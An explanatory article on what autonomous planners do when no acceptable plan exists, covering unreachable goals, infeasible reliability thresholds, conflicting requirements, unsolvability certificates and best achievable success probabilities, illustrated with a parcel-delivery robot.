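# When an autonomous system has no acceptable plan: unreachable goals, infeasible reliability thresholds and safe failure

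## What does it mean for an autonomous system to have no acceptable plan?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that people have set for it, such as a drone that surveys a flooded town or a robot that carries parcels through an office building. Many of these systems use a program called a planner, which takes a description of the situation, looks for a course of action that should lead to the goal, and looks again when circumstances change. Checking tools can confirm that a plan meets its requirements before the system adopts it, but the planner has to find a plan first. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025) argue that every plan their method adopts for people and robots in a vineyard is correct, but concede that "we cannot guarantee that a plan exists".

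An autonomous system with no acceptable plan still has to do something. The right action depends on why it has no plan, but planners often just return "failure" or run out of time, whatever the cause.

### A robot, a lift and a ramp

A robot in the lobby of an office building has a parcel to deliver to an upper floor and 5 units of battery charge. It can try the lift, which uses 2 units and delivers the parcel with probability 0.9. If the lift attempt fails, the robot is still in the lobby but has used the 2 units. It can take the ramp, which uses 3 units and delivers the parcel with probability 0.95; otherwise the robot gets stuck partway up and can do nothing more. It can also return from the lobby to its charging bay, which uses 1 unit, always works and ends the run with the parcel undelivered.

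A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here that means the robot's position and remaining charge, so "in the lobby with 5 units" and "in the lobby with 3 units" are different states. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, and it may have several possible outcomes. The *goal* is the set of states in which the job is done, which here means the parcel is upstairs. States, actions and the probability of each outcome together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) formally defines an MDP as a finite set of states, one of them the initial state; a finite set of actions; and a function that assigns a probability distribution over next states to each state and each action available in it. These probabilities cover only the outcomes of actions, so the robot still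 has to choose which action to take in each state.

A *plan* fills in those choices. In its simplest form, it is a sequence of actions, which is enough when every action has exactly one outcome. The delivery robot needs more, because its next move after a lift attempt depends on whether the attempt worked. A *policy* is a plan that specifies an action for every state the robot may be in. One policy is to try the lift at 5 units, try it again at 3 units, and go back to the bay at 1 unit.

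The lecture slides *Probabilistic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) use a small map to show how a gap in a policy can lower a robot's chance of reaching its goal. At a fork, a robot with unreliable steering takes the intended road with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. If it has instructions only for the intended road, it reaches its goal 80% of the time. Adding an instruction for the place where the wrong road ends raises that to 100%.

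The percentages in Nau's example are success probabilities. Once a policy fixes the robot's choices, the probability of each possible run of the model is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The policy's *success probability* is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end at the goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) write it as P^π(s) for policy π starting from state s. They write the *best achievable probability*, the highest that any policy attains from s, as P\*(s).

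A state with P\*(s) = 0 is a *dead end*. The delivery robot is in an obvious dead end when it is stuck on the ramp, and a less obvious one when it is in the lobby with 1 unit of charge. In the lobby it can still drive and shows no fault, but it only has enough charge to go home. Nau calls a state with no actions left an immediate dead end and a state like the lobby one a deep dead end. A monitor that only checks whether the robot can still move will miss deep dead ends.

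Requirements are specified in addition to the model. The *reliability threshold*, θ, is the lowest success probability they allow, which was 0.95 in the vineyard. A *verified plan* is one that a checking tool has shown, within the model, to meet every requirement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish two uses of such tools. Verification of an MDP checks whether a requirement holds under every policy, while synthesis looks for one policy under which it holds. If the threshold is the only requirement, an acceptable plan exists exactly when P\*(s₀) ≥ θ, where s₀ is the robot's starting state.

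### How a plan disappears during the work

Self-adaptive systems revise their own behaviour in operation. They are usually designed as a loop, which *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) traces to Kephart and Chess in 2003. One component monitors the system and its surroundings, a second analyses the situation and the options for adapting, a third plans the change, and a fourth carries it out. All four read from and write to a shared store of knowledge, which typically holds models of the system and its environment.

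*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates the planning step with a drone whose new plan is to abandon the mission and land safely. Landing is still a plan, but it serves a different goal, and it is available only because the drone's designers provided it.

In some implementations, such as the robot framework in *ROSA* (2025), the components communicate only through the central knowledge base. If the planning step in such a design records only that it failed, the rest of the loop receives no other information about the failure.

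A robot can start with an acceptable plan and later have none. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) lists what can change during operation: operators add, remove or update tasks; quality goals change or conflict; and parallel missions use the same space and resources.

Bad luck can also leave the robot without an acceptable plan. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.98. From the lobby with 5 units of charge, the robot has a policy that meets this threshold, because a failed lift attempt leaves enough charge for another try. If the lift attempt fails, the robot has 3 units left, and its best option is the ramp, with a 0.95 probability of success. A loop that reapplies the threshold from the current state will then report that no acceptable plan exists, even though the verified policy allowed for this failure. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to say whether it applies to the whole mission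 or to what remains of it.

### Four causes of the same failure

#### The goal is unreachable

If the lift is out of order and a van blocks the ramp, the robot can only return to its bay, so P\*(s₀) is zero and the planning problem is *unsolvable*. A vineyard task that no path reaches, one of the two examples Vázquez and colleagues give, is also unsolvable. Benchmarks contain such problems too. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) reports that, in a set of problems about battery-powered robots, the planner OPTIC correctly identified 101 instances as unsolvable before its main search began, because no robot had enough charge to move.

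When a goal is unreachable, neither a lower threshold nor more computing time helps, because every plan has zero probability of success and so fails any threshold above zero. Somebody has to move the van, repair the lift or name another drop-off point. Until then, the robot should keep its last unit of charge for the trip home.

#### The threshold is infeasible

If both routes are open again but the required success probability is 0.999, the robot still has no acceptable plan. The battery has enough charge for at most two attempts. Either attempt can fail, and however the robot combines them, the probability that the delivery fails is greater than one in a thousand. The robot has a plan that is good enough for delivering a parcel, but the requirement rules it out. The other example from Vázquez and colleagues, a required success probability above 0.99, is the same kind of case.

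Some risk is inherent in the task. Kolobov and colleagues note that 1 − P\*(s) is the smallest chance of running into a dead end under any policy. They give the example of climbing Everest, where no plan removes the risk of death. The standard model for such problems had excluded these cases by requiring a policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state.

Formally, an unreachable goal is the extreme case of an infeasible threshold. In practice the two need different handling, because a robot facing an infeasible threshold can still report the highest probability of success it can achieve. A person can then decide whether to accept that probability or fit a larger battery.

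A reliability threshold that one controller fails to meet may still be feasible. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, models a battery-limited drone that searches a small grid for two objects and carries them to a depot. A fixed controller, which recharged only when the battery fell to a set level, completed the mission with probability 0.948 to 0.962 across six layouts. Controllers computed by the model checker PRISM for the same layouts succeeded with probability 0.970 to 0.987. Someone who had tried only the fixed controller might have concluded that a threshold of 0.97 was infeasible. Probabilities above 0.987 may also be possible, because PRISM was minimising mission time in those runs, not maximising the probability of success.

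#### The requirements conflict

Requirements that a system can meet one at a time may be impossible to meet together. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives the example of a time limit and an energy limit. Standard techniques compute one strategy that is best for time and another that is best for energy, but the first may waste energy and the second may waste time.

The delivery robot runs into this if its owner adds the rule that it must never get stranded. Trying the lift twice follows the rule, because after two failures the robot still has 1 unit left to get home. Suppose the owner also wants a success probability slightly higher than two lift attempts give. Trying the lift and then the ramp achieves that, because the ramp works more often than the lift, but the robot is stranded on the rare runs where both fail. Each demand can be met on its own, but no policy meets both.

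Checking each demand separately would reveal no problem. The test is whether a single strategy can meet all the probability bounds at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) calls this achievability and, when the goals are to reach given states, reduces the question to a linear program.

A conflict can also be hidden in the model. Partly to keep their model small, Giaquinta and colleagues barred the drone from any move that would leave it without enough charge to return to base. If the delivery robot's model included this sensible rule, the ramp would no longer be an option after a failed lift attempt. The planner would then report an infeasible threshold, although the cause would be a conflict between the threshold and a safety rule that nobody listed as a requirement.

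When demands conflict, people need to know which ones clash so that they can choose between them. If a user asks the planning assistant in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) why a task is unsolvable, it lists the sets of goals that conflict. It answers questions about how to fix the task by listing sets of goals to give up.

#### The planner has missed a plan

With the threshold again at 0.98, a planner might save time by considering only single attempts. It would compute a success probability of 0.9 for the lift and 0.95 for the ramp, and report that no plan qualifies, even though trying the lift a second time after a failure would qualify.

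Real planners limit their search in less crude ways, but they can also miss acceptable plans. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which language models write short lists of rules for controlling a system, and PRISM checks each list before the system uses it. The number of attempts is limited, so the method can fail even when a good controller exists. One test used the game Pac-Man and required that the ghosts catch the player with probability at most 0.56. The system served 23 of 36 episodes and deferred the other 13, all of which had a solution. A fallback method that computes a strategy for a single game directly from the model would have served them, but the researchers had switched it off to see where rule-writing fails.

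In longer games, of length 50, the threshold was only 0.009 above the lowest achievable probability of capture. An optimal strategy would have met it, but none of the controllers tested did. At length 100, the full model was too large to build, so it is not known whether an acceptable strategy exists.

If an acceptable plan exists but the planner failed to find it, the remedy is to search more or use a different planner. Relaxing the requirement would be a mistake, because the system could have met it.

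### Telling the causes apart

Failing to find a plan does not prove that none exists, unless the search was exhaustive or a separate argument shows that no plan can work. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 72 simulated missions in which a drone flies a recorded route and has to confirm and report the people it passes. Ordinary control strategies completed 43 missions, and a search with hindsight found a schedule that would have worked for 8 more. The researchers showed that another 12 were infeasible, because even the best available detector could not produce enough repeated sightings. They recorded the remaining 9 as unresolved because they had neither a working schedule nor a proof that none existed. A drone in the air has less information, because it cannot search a recording of a flight it has not finished.

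The people were physically visible often enough in all 72 missions. Twelve of the missions were infeasible because the detectors in the study were inadequate, and a better detector might make some of them feasible. Any claim that no plan exists likewise depends on a model, and the model may be wrong.

A system's estimates of how well its detectors work can be too low or too high. Bhattacharjya and colleagues compared the share of visible targets each detector was expected to find, using estimates fixed in advance, with the share it did find. One configuration was expected to find 0.007 of the targets and found 0.785, while another was expected to find 0.548 and found none. A system that relied on these estimates would have rejected a good detector, perhaps reporting that the mission was impossible, and might have flown with a useless one.

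When its model may be wrong, a robot should check again before giving anything up. The van may have left, or the 0.9 probability that the lift works may come from last year's maintenance log. If that figure is right, two failures in a row should happen about once in a hundred runs. A robot that sees two in a row on Monday and again on Tuesday has good reason to suspect that the lift is less reliable than the model assumes.

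## How can a planner prove that a goal is unreachable?

A program can check a plan by applying its actions in order from the initial state and testing whether the final state satisfies the goal. The claim that no plan exists cannot be checked this way, because it covers every possible sequence of actions. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, describes the problem in terms of a graph called the state space, which has a node for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. A proof has to show that no path in this graph runs from the initial state to a goal state. The graph is exponentially larger than the description of the problem. If a robot has 50 parcels, and each is either upstairs or still in the lobby, there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

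Most of this research concerns *classical planning*, where every action has exactly one outcome and the planner knows the initial state completely. The delivery robot's lift and ramp attempts can fail, but classical methods still apply if the modeller turns each outcome into a separate action, such as "take the lift and arrive" and "take the lift and fail". The planner can then choose the outcome of each attempt. This makes its plans unrealistically optimistic, but a plan exists exactly when P\*(s₀) is above zero. If this model has no plan, the robot cannot reach the goal.

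Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. NP, which most theorists believe is a smaller class, contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, no proof format can give every unsolvable planning problem a short, quickly checkable proof of unsolvability.

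Plans can be very long too. Moving a Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves. In practice most plans are short, whereas proofs of unsolvability tend to grow exponentially unless the proof format is very carefully designed, as *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* points out.

### Searching every reachable state

Exhaustive search keeps a list of the states it has reached, starting with the initial state. It applies every available action to each state on the list and adds any new state that results. If it processes the whole list without finding a goal state, the problem is unsolvable.

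With the lift out of order and a van on the ramp, the delivery robot is in the lobby with 5 units of charge, and its only available action is to go home. That leads to the bay with 4 units, where no action is available. The search therefore ends after two states, having covered every state the robot can reach.

Larger problems need pruning, which means skipping states that are not worth exploring. Planners usually prune with a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Röger's *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* explains that for the proof to hold, the heuristic must be safe, meaning that it gives an infinite estimate only for states from which the goal cannot be reached. If a search with a safe heuristic runs out of states, the problem is unsolvable. A planner that also discards states because they look unpromising can run out of states without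 proving that the goal is unreachable.

Safe heuristics typically work on an easier version of the problem. One kind ignores the facts that actions make false, so a truck that drives from A to B counts as being in both places afterwards. Any plan for the real problem also works in the easier version, so if the easier version has no plan, the real problem has none either. If the easier version does have a plan, the real problem may still have none.

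### Dropping variables

A problem also becomes easier when the planner ignores part of the state. Suppose the delivery robot's model has four variables: its position (lobby, ramp, bay or upper floor), its charge (0 to 5 units), whether the lift works and whether the ramp is clear. That makes 4 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 96 states. A *projection* keeps some of these variables and deletes every condition and effect that mentions the others.

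Keeping only position, lift and ramp leaves 16 states. In this projection the robot can still only go home, so the projection is unsolvable, and so is the full problem, whatever the charge. Keeping only position and lift doesn't prove that the goal is unreachable, because it removes the condition that the ramp must be clear and lets the projected robot use the ramp even when the van is blocking it.

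Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013) turned the idea into a systematic test in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*. Their program checks each variable alone, then every pair, and so on up to subsets of some size k. For a fixed k, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the number of subsets rises steeply with k. One test problem has 70 variables, which give 2,415 pairs and 916,895 subsets of four. Skipping subsets that cannot matter, such as those without a goal variable, reduced the subsets of four to 102,510.

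The program proved all six test problems unsolvable within limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. For one problem, it had to go up to subsets of seven variables. Under the same limits, general-purpose planners proved only one of the six unsolvable. A blind search, which uses no heuristic, did so in 10 seconds, while the heuristic-guided planners that succeeded took more than 16 minutes.

In one problem, a truck that holds a single package has to carry two packages along a one-way road. Elsewhere, another truck has eight packages it can easily deliver. The ordinary planners ran out of time or memory because the easy deliveries can be combined in a huge number of ways. A projection onto four variables leaves those deliveries out, and proving the goal unreachable with it took 106 milliseconds.

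Bäckström and colleagues also constructed a problem that defeats their method. It has a ring of switches, all off, and an action can turn on a switch only if its neighbour is already on. The goal is to turn one switch on. No action is possible, so exhaustive search finishes after a single state. But dropping any switch from the model removes the condition on turning on the next, which makes the projection solvable, so only the complete set of variables can prove that the goal is unreachable.

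### Storing dead ends in advance

Projections can help even when none of them settles the whole problem. Pommerening and Seipp (2016), in *Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database*, describe a planner that uses them to collect dead ends before its search begins. It works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of variables, called a pattern, and project the problem onto it.
2. Find the projected states that are reachable from the start but from which the projected goal is unreachable.
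3. Store those states and discard the rest of the projection.
4. Repeat with other patterns, moving to larger ones when all patterns of the current size are done.
5. Search the full problem breadth-first and skip every state that matches a stored dead end.

If the lift and ramp are open again, a pattern of position and charge would yield the entry "in the lobby with 1 unit", which is the deep dead end from the previous section. This entry holds whether or not the lift works and whatever else the full model contains, so it can rule out many full states.

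If an entry matches the initial state, the planner reports the problem as unsolvable without searching. Otherwise it stops collecting after 900 seconds or 10 million entries, or when it runs out of useful patterns. Stopping early leaves fewer stored dead ends, so the planner has to search more states, but every state it skips is still a real dead end.

### The 2016 competition

The first Unsolvability International Planning Competition, held in 2016, rewarded planners for proving that a task had no plan, whereas planning competitions had long rewarded finding plans. Planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each task and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". They earned points only for correct answers of "unsolvable", and speed broke ties.

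The organisers mixed in solvable tasks, some of them hard, to deter entrants from answering "unsolvable" whenever a search took too long. A planner that gave even one false "unsolvable" was disqualified from that task's whole domain, or family of tasks. The organisers needed this penalty because they could not check whether an entrant had a proof.

Three versions of a planner called Aidos competed, and each proved more tasks unsolvable than any other team's planner, according to the description published with its code, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020). Aidos is a portfolio, a planner that runs several methods in turn. In *Fast Downward Aidos* (2016), Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues describe how they used automatic tuning to produce 23 configurations, then used the results to build three new ones by hand. Together, these three solved every task that any of the 23 could solve. Aidos 1 spends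 most of its 30 minutes on dead-end pattern databases and the rest on two methods called dead-end potentials and resource detection.

Dead-end potentials assign a number to each state so that no action lowers it and the initial state has a higher number than any goal state. A pebble puzzle from the competition illustrates the method. Pebbles start on the corner square of a board and the two squares next to it. A move replaces one pebble with two, placed on the two adjacent squares farther from the corner, if both are free. The goal is to empty the three original squares.

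We can give a pebble in the corner weight 1 and halve the weight for every step away from the corner. Each move replaces one pebble with two of half its weight, so the total never changes. The three starting pebbles have a total weight of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. On a finite board, all the other squares add up to less than 2 even when full, so the pebbles can't all leave their starting squares and the goal is unreachable. A planner can look for weights of this kind, called dead-end potentials, by solving a set of linear inequalities. This method proved all 23 pebble tasks unsolvable, compared with 6 for blind search.

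Resource detection looks for a variable that can only decrease, such as fuel, and checks whether the rest of the problem can be solved with the amount available. It gave Aidos no advantage in the competition, although it seems well suited to battery-powered robots. It handles only one resource at a time. In tasks with two rovers, it counted only one rover's energy use, so the check allowed the other rover to achieve all the goals without using any energy.

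After the competition, Seipp and colleagues reran the planners on the same hardware. Aidos 1 proved 263 tasks unsolvable, Aidos 2 proved 261 and Aidos 3 proved 251. The full set had 455 tasks, some of them solvable. The benchmark list in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) implies that 333 were unsolvable, so Aidos 1 identified about four in five of them. Blind search proved 174 unsolvable with the same preprocessing and 137 without it. Blind search could therefore handle much of the benchmark, and the more sophisticated methods' lead came from a few domains where they settled nearly every task.

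### A certificate for the delivery robot

Disqualification may be enough to discourage guessing in a competition, but a robot's operator needs to know whether a particular answer is right. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) tested a leading planner against a version of its method that they had proved correct. The planner had bugs that sometimes made it wrongly report that a problem had no plan of a given length.

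A *certificate of unsolvability* lets a separate program check the answer. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed one that consists of a set of states S with three properties:

- S contains the initial state.
- S contains no goal state.
- Every action that is available in a state in S leads to a state in S.

The last property makes the set *inductive*, and a set with all of these properties is an *inductive certificate*. A plan would have to start inside S and end outside it, but no action leads out of S. Every unsolvable problem has such a certificate, because the set of all its reachable states qualifies.

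For the robot with both routes closed, the reachable states are "lobby, 5 units" and "bay, 4 units", with the lift out of order and the ramp blocked in both. Together, these two states form a certificate. A checker would reject the lobby state alone, because the robot can leave that set by going home.

The description *the lift is out of order, the ramp is blocked and the robot is not on the upper floor* is a better certificate for the same problem. It covers 18 states, most of which the robot will never be in, and it passes all three tests. The initial state fits the description, no goal state does, and no action leads out of the set. The lift action needs a working lift and the ramp action needs a clear ramp, so neither is available in any of these states. Going home changes only the robot's position and charge, and the bay is not on the upper floor, so the robot stays in the set. The description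 would be just as short for a battery with 5,000 units, whereas a list of reachable states can grow with every variable in the model.

If the model included an action in which a caretaker moves the van, that action would lead out of the set and the certificate would fail. A valid certificate rules out only plans made up of actions in the model.

Real certificates use logical formulas in much the same way. Eriksson and colleagues allow three formats in which the tests are fast enough that a checker's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate. To test the third property, the checker builds a formula for each action that describes all the pairs of states the action connects, then confirms that every pair that starts in the set also ends in it. These tests do not depend on how the planner found the certificate.

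### Proofs built from rules

A single set of states is an awkward format when a planner combines several methods. If two heuristics describe their dead ends with different kinds of formula, there may be no compact way to merge the formulas. In their 2018 paper, Eriksson and colleagues replaced the single set with a proof made of small steps.

The proof is about *dead* states, which here means states that no plan passes through. This is broader than "dead end", because it also covers states that the system can never reach from the start. The proof begins with simple facts about sets of states that a checker can test directly, then applies a fixed list of rules. Let X be the 18-state set from the robot's certificate. The checker first confirms that X contains the initial state, that X contains no goal state and that no action leads out of X. The proof then runs:

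1. The empty set is dead.
2. The set of goal states in X is empty, so it is dead.
3. No action leads out of X, and the goal states in X are dead, so X is dead.
4. The initial state belongs to X, so it is dead.
5. The initial state is dead, so the problem is unsolvable.

Other rules work backwards from the goal and can show that a set of states is dead because the only ways into it are from states already known to be dead. A long proof can use both directions and combine dead ends found by different heuristics. If the proof is wrong, the checker can identify the exact step that fails.

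Eriksson and colleagues tested the system on 697 unsolvable tasks, giving planners 30 minutes and the checker four hours. With one standard heuristic, the ordinary planner reported 211 tasks as unsolvable. The proof-producing version finished 168 of them, and the checker confirmed 167. With the older inductive certificates, only 125 were confirmed. With another heuristic, the new proofs raised the number confirmed from 163 to 184. In the most extreme case, the new proof was 60 kilobytes and the inductive certificate was 19.2 gigabytes.

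The overhead of certifying depends heavily on the planner. The first heuristic gave about a fifth fewer answers because of the extra work. A planner that learns from the dead ends it meets lost almost none. It settled 385 tasks when it didn't have to produce proofs, and the checker confirmed 383 when it did.

That planner's first proofs were invalid in two domains because its code used a stronger heuristic than the published one, and the proofs left out facts that the code relied on. Checking the planner's answers alone would not have exposed the mismatch. Adding the missing facts fixed the problem.

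Eriksson's C++ checker for this proof system could itself contain bugs. The 2026 thesis *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* aimed to replace it with one proven correct in the proof assistant Lean. The finished program is available on Reservoir, Lean's package index, as *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*.

All these proofs are written for machines. A building manager would learn very little from a list of dead sets, so explanations for people need other methods.

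### Proving that a plan costs too much

Sometimes a goal is reachable, but every plan uses more fuel, money or charge than the system has. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) introduced certificates that no plan costs less than some bound B. Such a certificate can show that a plan of cost B is the cheapest possible. The same framework also covers problems with no plan.

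The certificate resembles an inductive set, but it describes pairs made up of a state and the cost of getting there. Take the delivery robot with both routes open, and count units of charge as the cost. The claim is that no delivery costs less than 2 units. A suitable description is *the parcel is not upstairs, or the robot has spent at least 2 units*. The certificate has to prove three statements:

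- The description is true at the start, when the robot has spent nothing. It is, because the parcel is in the lobby.
- No action makes it false. The lift costs 2 units and the ramp 3, so the robot has spent enough by the time it arrives.
- It is false for any goal state reached at a cost below 2. It is, because the parcel would be upstairs and the robot would have spent too little.

This bound explains the robot's dead end at 1 unit of charge.

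Dold and colleagues write these statements as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. This format suits sums of costs, and an existing proof checker, VeriPB, can check the proofs. They showed how to add such proofs to A\*, the standard algorithm for finding cheapest plans. In June 2026, Traytel's *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* gave a machine-checked proof that the format is sound, meaning that a valid certificate guarantees the bound.

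### Problems with clocks and numbers

Robots also have to plan actions that take time and overlap. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, first released in October 2025 and later extended to problems with numbers, presents a checker for such problems that doesn't require rewriting a temporal planner. A program translates the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. There is one automaton for each action and one for the whole problem. An existing tool, TChecker, then searches the network and produces a certificate that the goal is unreachable, which a separate checker tests.

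The translation is complicated enough to be a likely source of errors, so the researchers proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their main theorem is that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal, so if the network cannot reach its goal, no plan exists. By design, the translation tests some numerical conditions only at the start and end of an action, so the network may allow a plan that breaks a condition midway. The checker may therefore fail to prove that some unreachable goals are unreachable, but it can never prove this of a reachable goal.

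The formal development is about 43,000 lines long. The extension to numbers makes up more than a third of it, and AI models wrote over 99% of that extension. Isabelle checks every step regardless of who wrote it. Users still have to trust the program that reads the problem, the one that fills in its action templates, the compiler and the hardware. They do not have to trust TChecker, because a faulty certificate would fail the final check.

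The experiments compared this system with unverified tools on 397 problems, with 30 minutes and 48 GB per run. The table gives the number of problems each tool proved unsolvable.

| Domain | Problems | Verified system | OPTIC | nuXmv | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending fuses by matchlight | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Synchronised jobs | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Painting | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Pallet robots, more charge | 128 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
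| Pallet robots, less charge | 240 | 68 | 100 | 112 | 54 |
| Total | 397 | 75 | 106 | 146 | 66 |

The verified system beat UPPAAL, a well-established model checker, but only because of the last domain. The verified system did worst on the pallet robots with more charge. A fuller battery lets a robot do more before it runs out, so there are far more states to search. These problems are unsolvable because of the relation between charge and distance. The model checker nuXmv did best, partly because it looks for a general relation of this kind instead of listing states.

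In the matchlight problems, a person can prove with a short argument that the goal is unreachable. One match burns for 5 seconds, mending a fuse takes 2 seconds, and the worker has one free hand, so each match gives enough light to mend at most two fuses. With m matches and f fuses, the job is impossible whenever 2m < f. None of the tools found that inequality. They worked through the possible orders of lighting and mending, and the best of them solved three of the nine problems.

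### Where proof runs out

Classical planning has finitely many states, so exhaustive search can determine whether any goal is reachable, given enough time and memory. Once a model contains numbers that can grow without limit, planning becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every problem in finite time. Such numbers can store a program's memory, so a planning problem can encode the question of whether a program ever halts, which Turing showed to be undecidable. A planner that tries longer and longer sequences of actions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't.

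Small details of the model can determine whether planning is decidable. Temporal planning is PSPACE-complete if copies of the same action cannot overlap, but undecidable if they can and conflicting actions can follow each other with arbitrarily small gaps. Continuous change, such as a battery that drains along a curve, turns planning into a question about hybrid automata, which combine discrete steps with differential equations. The general problem for these automata is also undecidable.

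Undecidability means that no method works for every problem, but many individual proofs are still possible. The robot's 18-state certificate would be valid even if the robot's charge could be any number, because the proof doesn't use the charge. The temporal checker avoids undecidability by calculating limits for each number in advance, which leaves finitely many values to consider.

Sampling-based motion planners look for a path through physical space by picking random positions of the robot, discarding those that collide with something and joining the rest into a network of short, safe movements. If a path with some room to spare exists, the chance of finding it approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but if there is no path, the planner keeps sampling. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 cm wide and the van leaves a gap of 62 cm. After ten thousand samples the planner may well have found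 no way through, and it would return the same result for a gap of 58 cm, which is too narrow for the robot.

It is easy to prove that the robot can't pass through the 58 cm gap, because the robot is wider than the gap. In general, a proof of infeasibility needs a barrier, which is a closed surface in the space of all robot positions that surrounds the start, excludes the goal and consists entirely of positions in which the robot would collide with something. The barrier serves the same purpose as the inductive set, because no continuous movement can cross it. Finding a barrier is hard for a robot arm because each joint adds a dimension to the space. Random samples are not enough to confirm one, since the surface can still have a hole between the sampled points.

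A timeout does not prove that a goal is unreachable. It shows only that a particular planner found no answer in the time it ran on a particular computer. The verified temporal system gave no answer on 322 of its 397 problems, and the other tools proved many of those unsolvable. Planners also time out on solvable problems, which is why the 2016 organisers included hard solvable problems. A language model's claim that a task is impossible is no better as proof than a timeout unless it includes an argument that can be checked.

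A robot's software should therefore keep the competition's third answer, "unknown". If the planner stops after 30 seconds, the robot should record that it found no plan in that time, and which planner and model it was using. If it recorded "unreachable" instead, the rest of the system might abandon a delivery for which a longer search would have found a plan.

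## When is a required success probability too high for any plan?

A robot that can reach its goal may still be unable to reach it often enough. To find out whether a reliability threshold is feasible, a planner computes the best achievable probability P\*(s) for each state s. Three rules define it:

- If s is a goal state, P\*(s) = 1.
- If s is a dead end, P\*(s) = 0.
- In any other state, P\*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

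The sum in the third rule averages the best achievable probabilities in the states that the action might lead to, weighting each by how likely the action is to lead there. The robot picks the action with the highest average. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the equations in this form and credits the standard method for solving them to Bellman in 1957.

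A threshold θ is infeasible exactly when it is higher than P\*(s₀), the best success probability from the start state. A threshold equal to P\*(s₀) is still feasible, because in a finite MDP some policy achieves that probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that, when the task is to reach a goal, this policy needs no randomness and no memory beyond the current state.

### The best policy for each level of charge

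Because every attempt uses charge, we can compute the delivery robot's values by starting from a nearly empty battery and working up. With 0 or 1 units of charge in the lobby, the robot is in a dead end. With 2 units, it can try the lift once. With 3, it can try either route once, and the ramp is better. With 4 or more, a failed lift attempt leaves enough charge for another attempt, so the value of trying the lift is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the best value with 2 fewer units.

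| Charge in the lobby | Lift first | Ramp first | Best achievable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | not enough charge | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

With 5 units, the best policy is to try the lift and then, if that fails, the ramp, so a threshold of 0.99 is feasible but 0.999 is not. With a sixth unit, the robot could try the lift three times, which would make 0.999 feasible. A single attempt is more likely to succeed on the ramp than on the lift, but the ramp only makes sense as the last attempt because a robot that fails there can't try anything else.

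These values change when conditions in the building change. If a van blocks the ramp, the robot's best plan with 5 units is to try the lift up to twice, which succeeds with probability 0.99. If the lift then deteriorates and works only 85% of the time, the same plan succeeds with probability 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775. A threshold of 0.98 would therefore still be feasible after the van arrived but not after the lift deteriorated. This assumes that the robot knows the lift's new success rate, which in practice it would have to estimate.

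Whoever sets a threshold can avoid an infeasible one by first computing P\*(s₀), the best achievable probability of success. Arya and colleagues did this in their tests on a model of a Mars rover, setting each problem's threshold at 95% of that probability.

### Cheapest plan or likeliest plan

Much of the research on planning with uncertain actions addresses the *stochastic shortest path problem*, which is to find the lowest-cost way to reach a goal, assuming the goal is reachable from every state. Kolobov and colleagues extended it to problems with dead ends by defining three classes of Markov decision process. In the first, dead ends exist but a good policy can avoid them with certainty. In the second, dead ends may be unavoidable, and the planner assigns a large but finite cost to reaching one. In the third, that cost is infinite, so the planner first maximises the probability of success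 and uses ordinary costs only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum.

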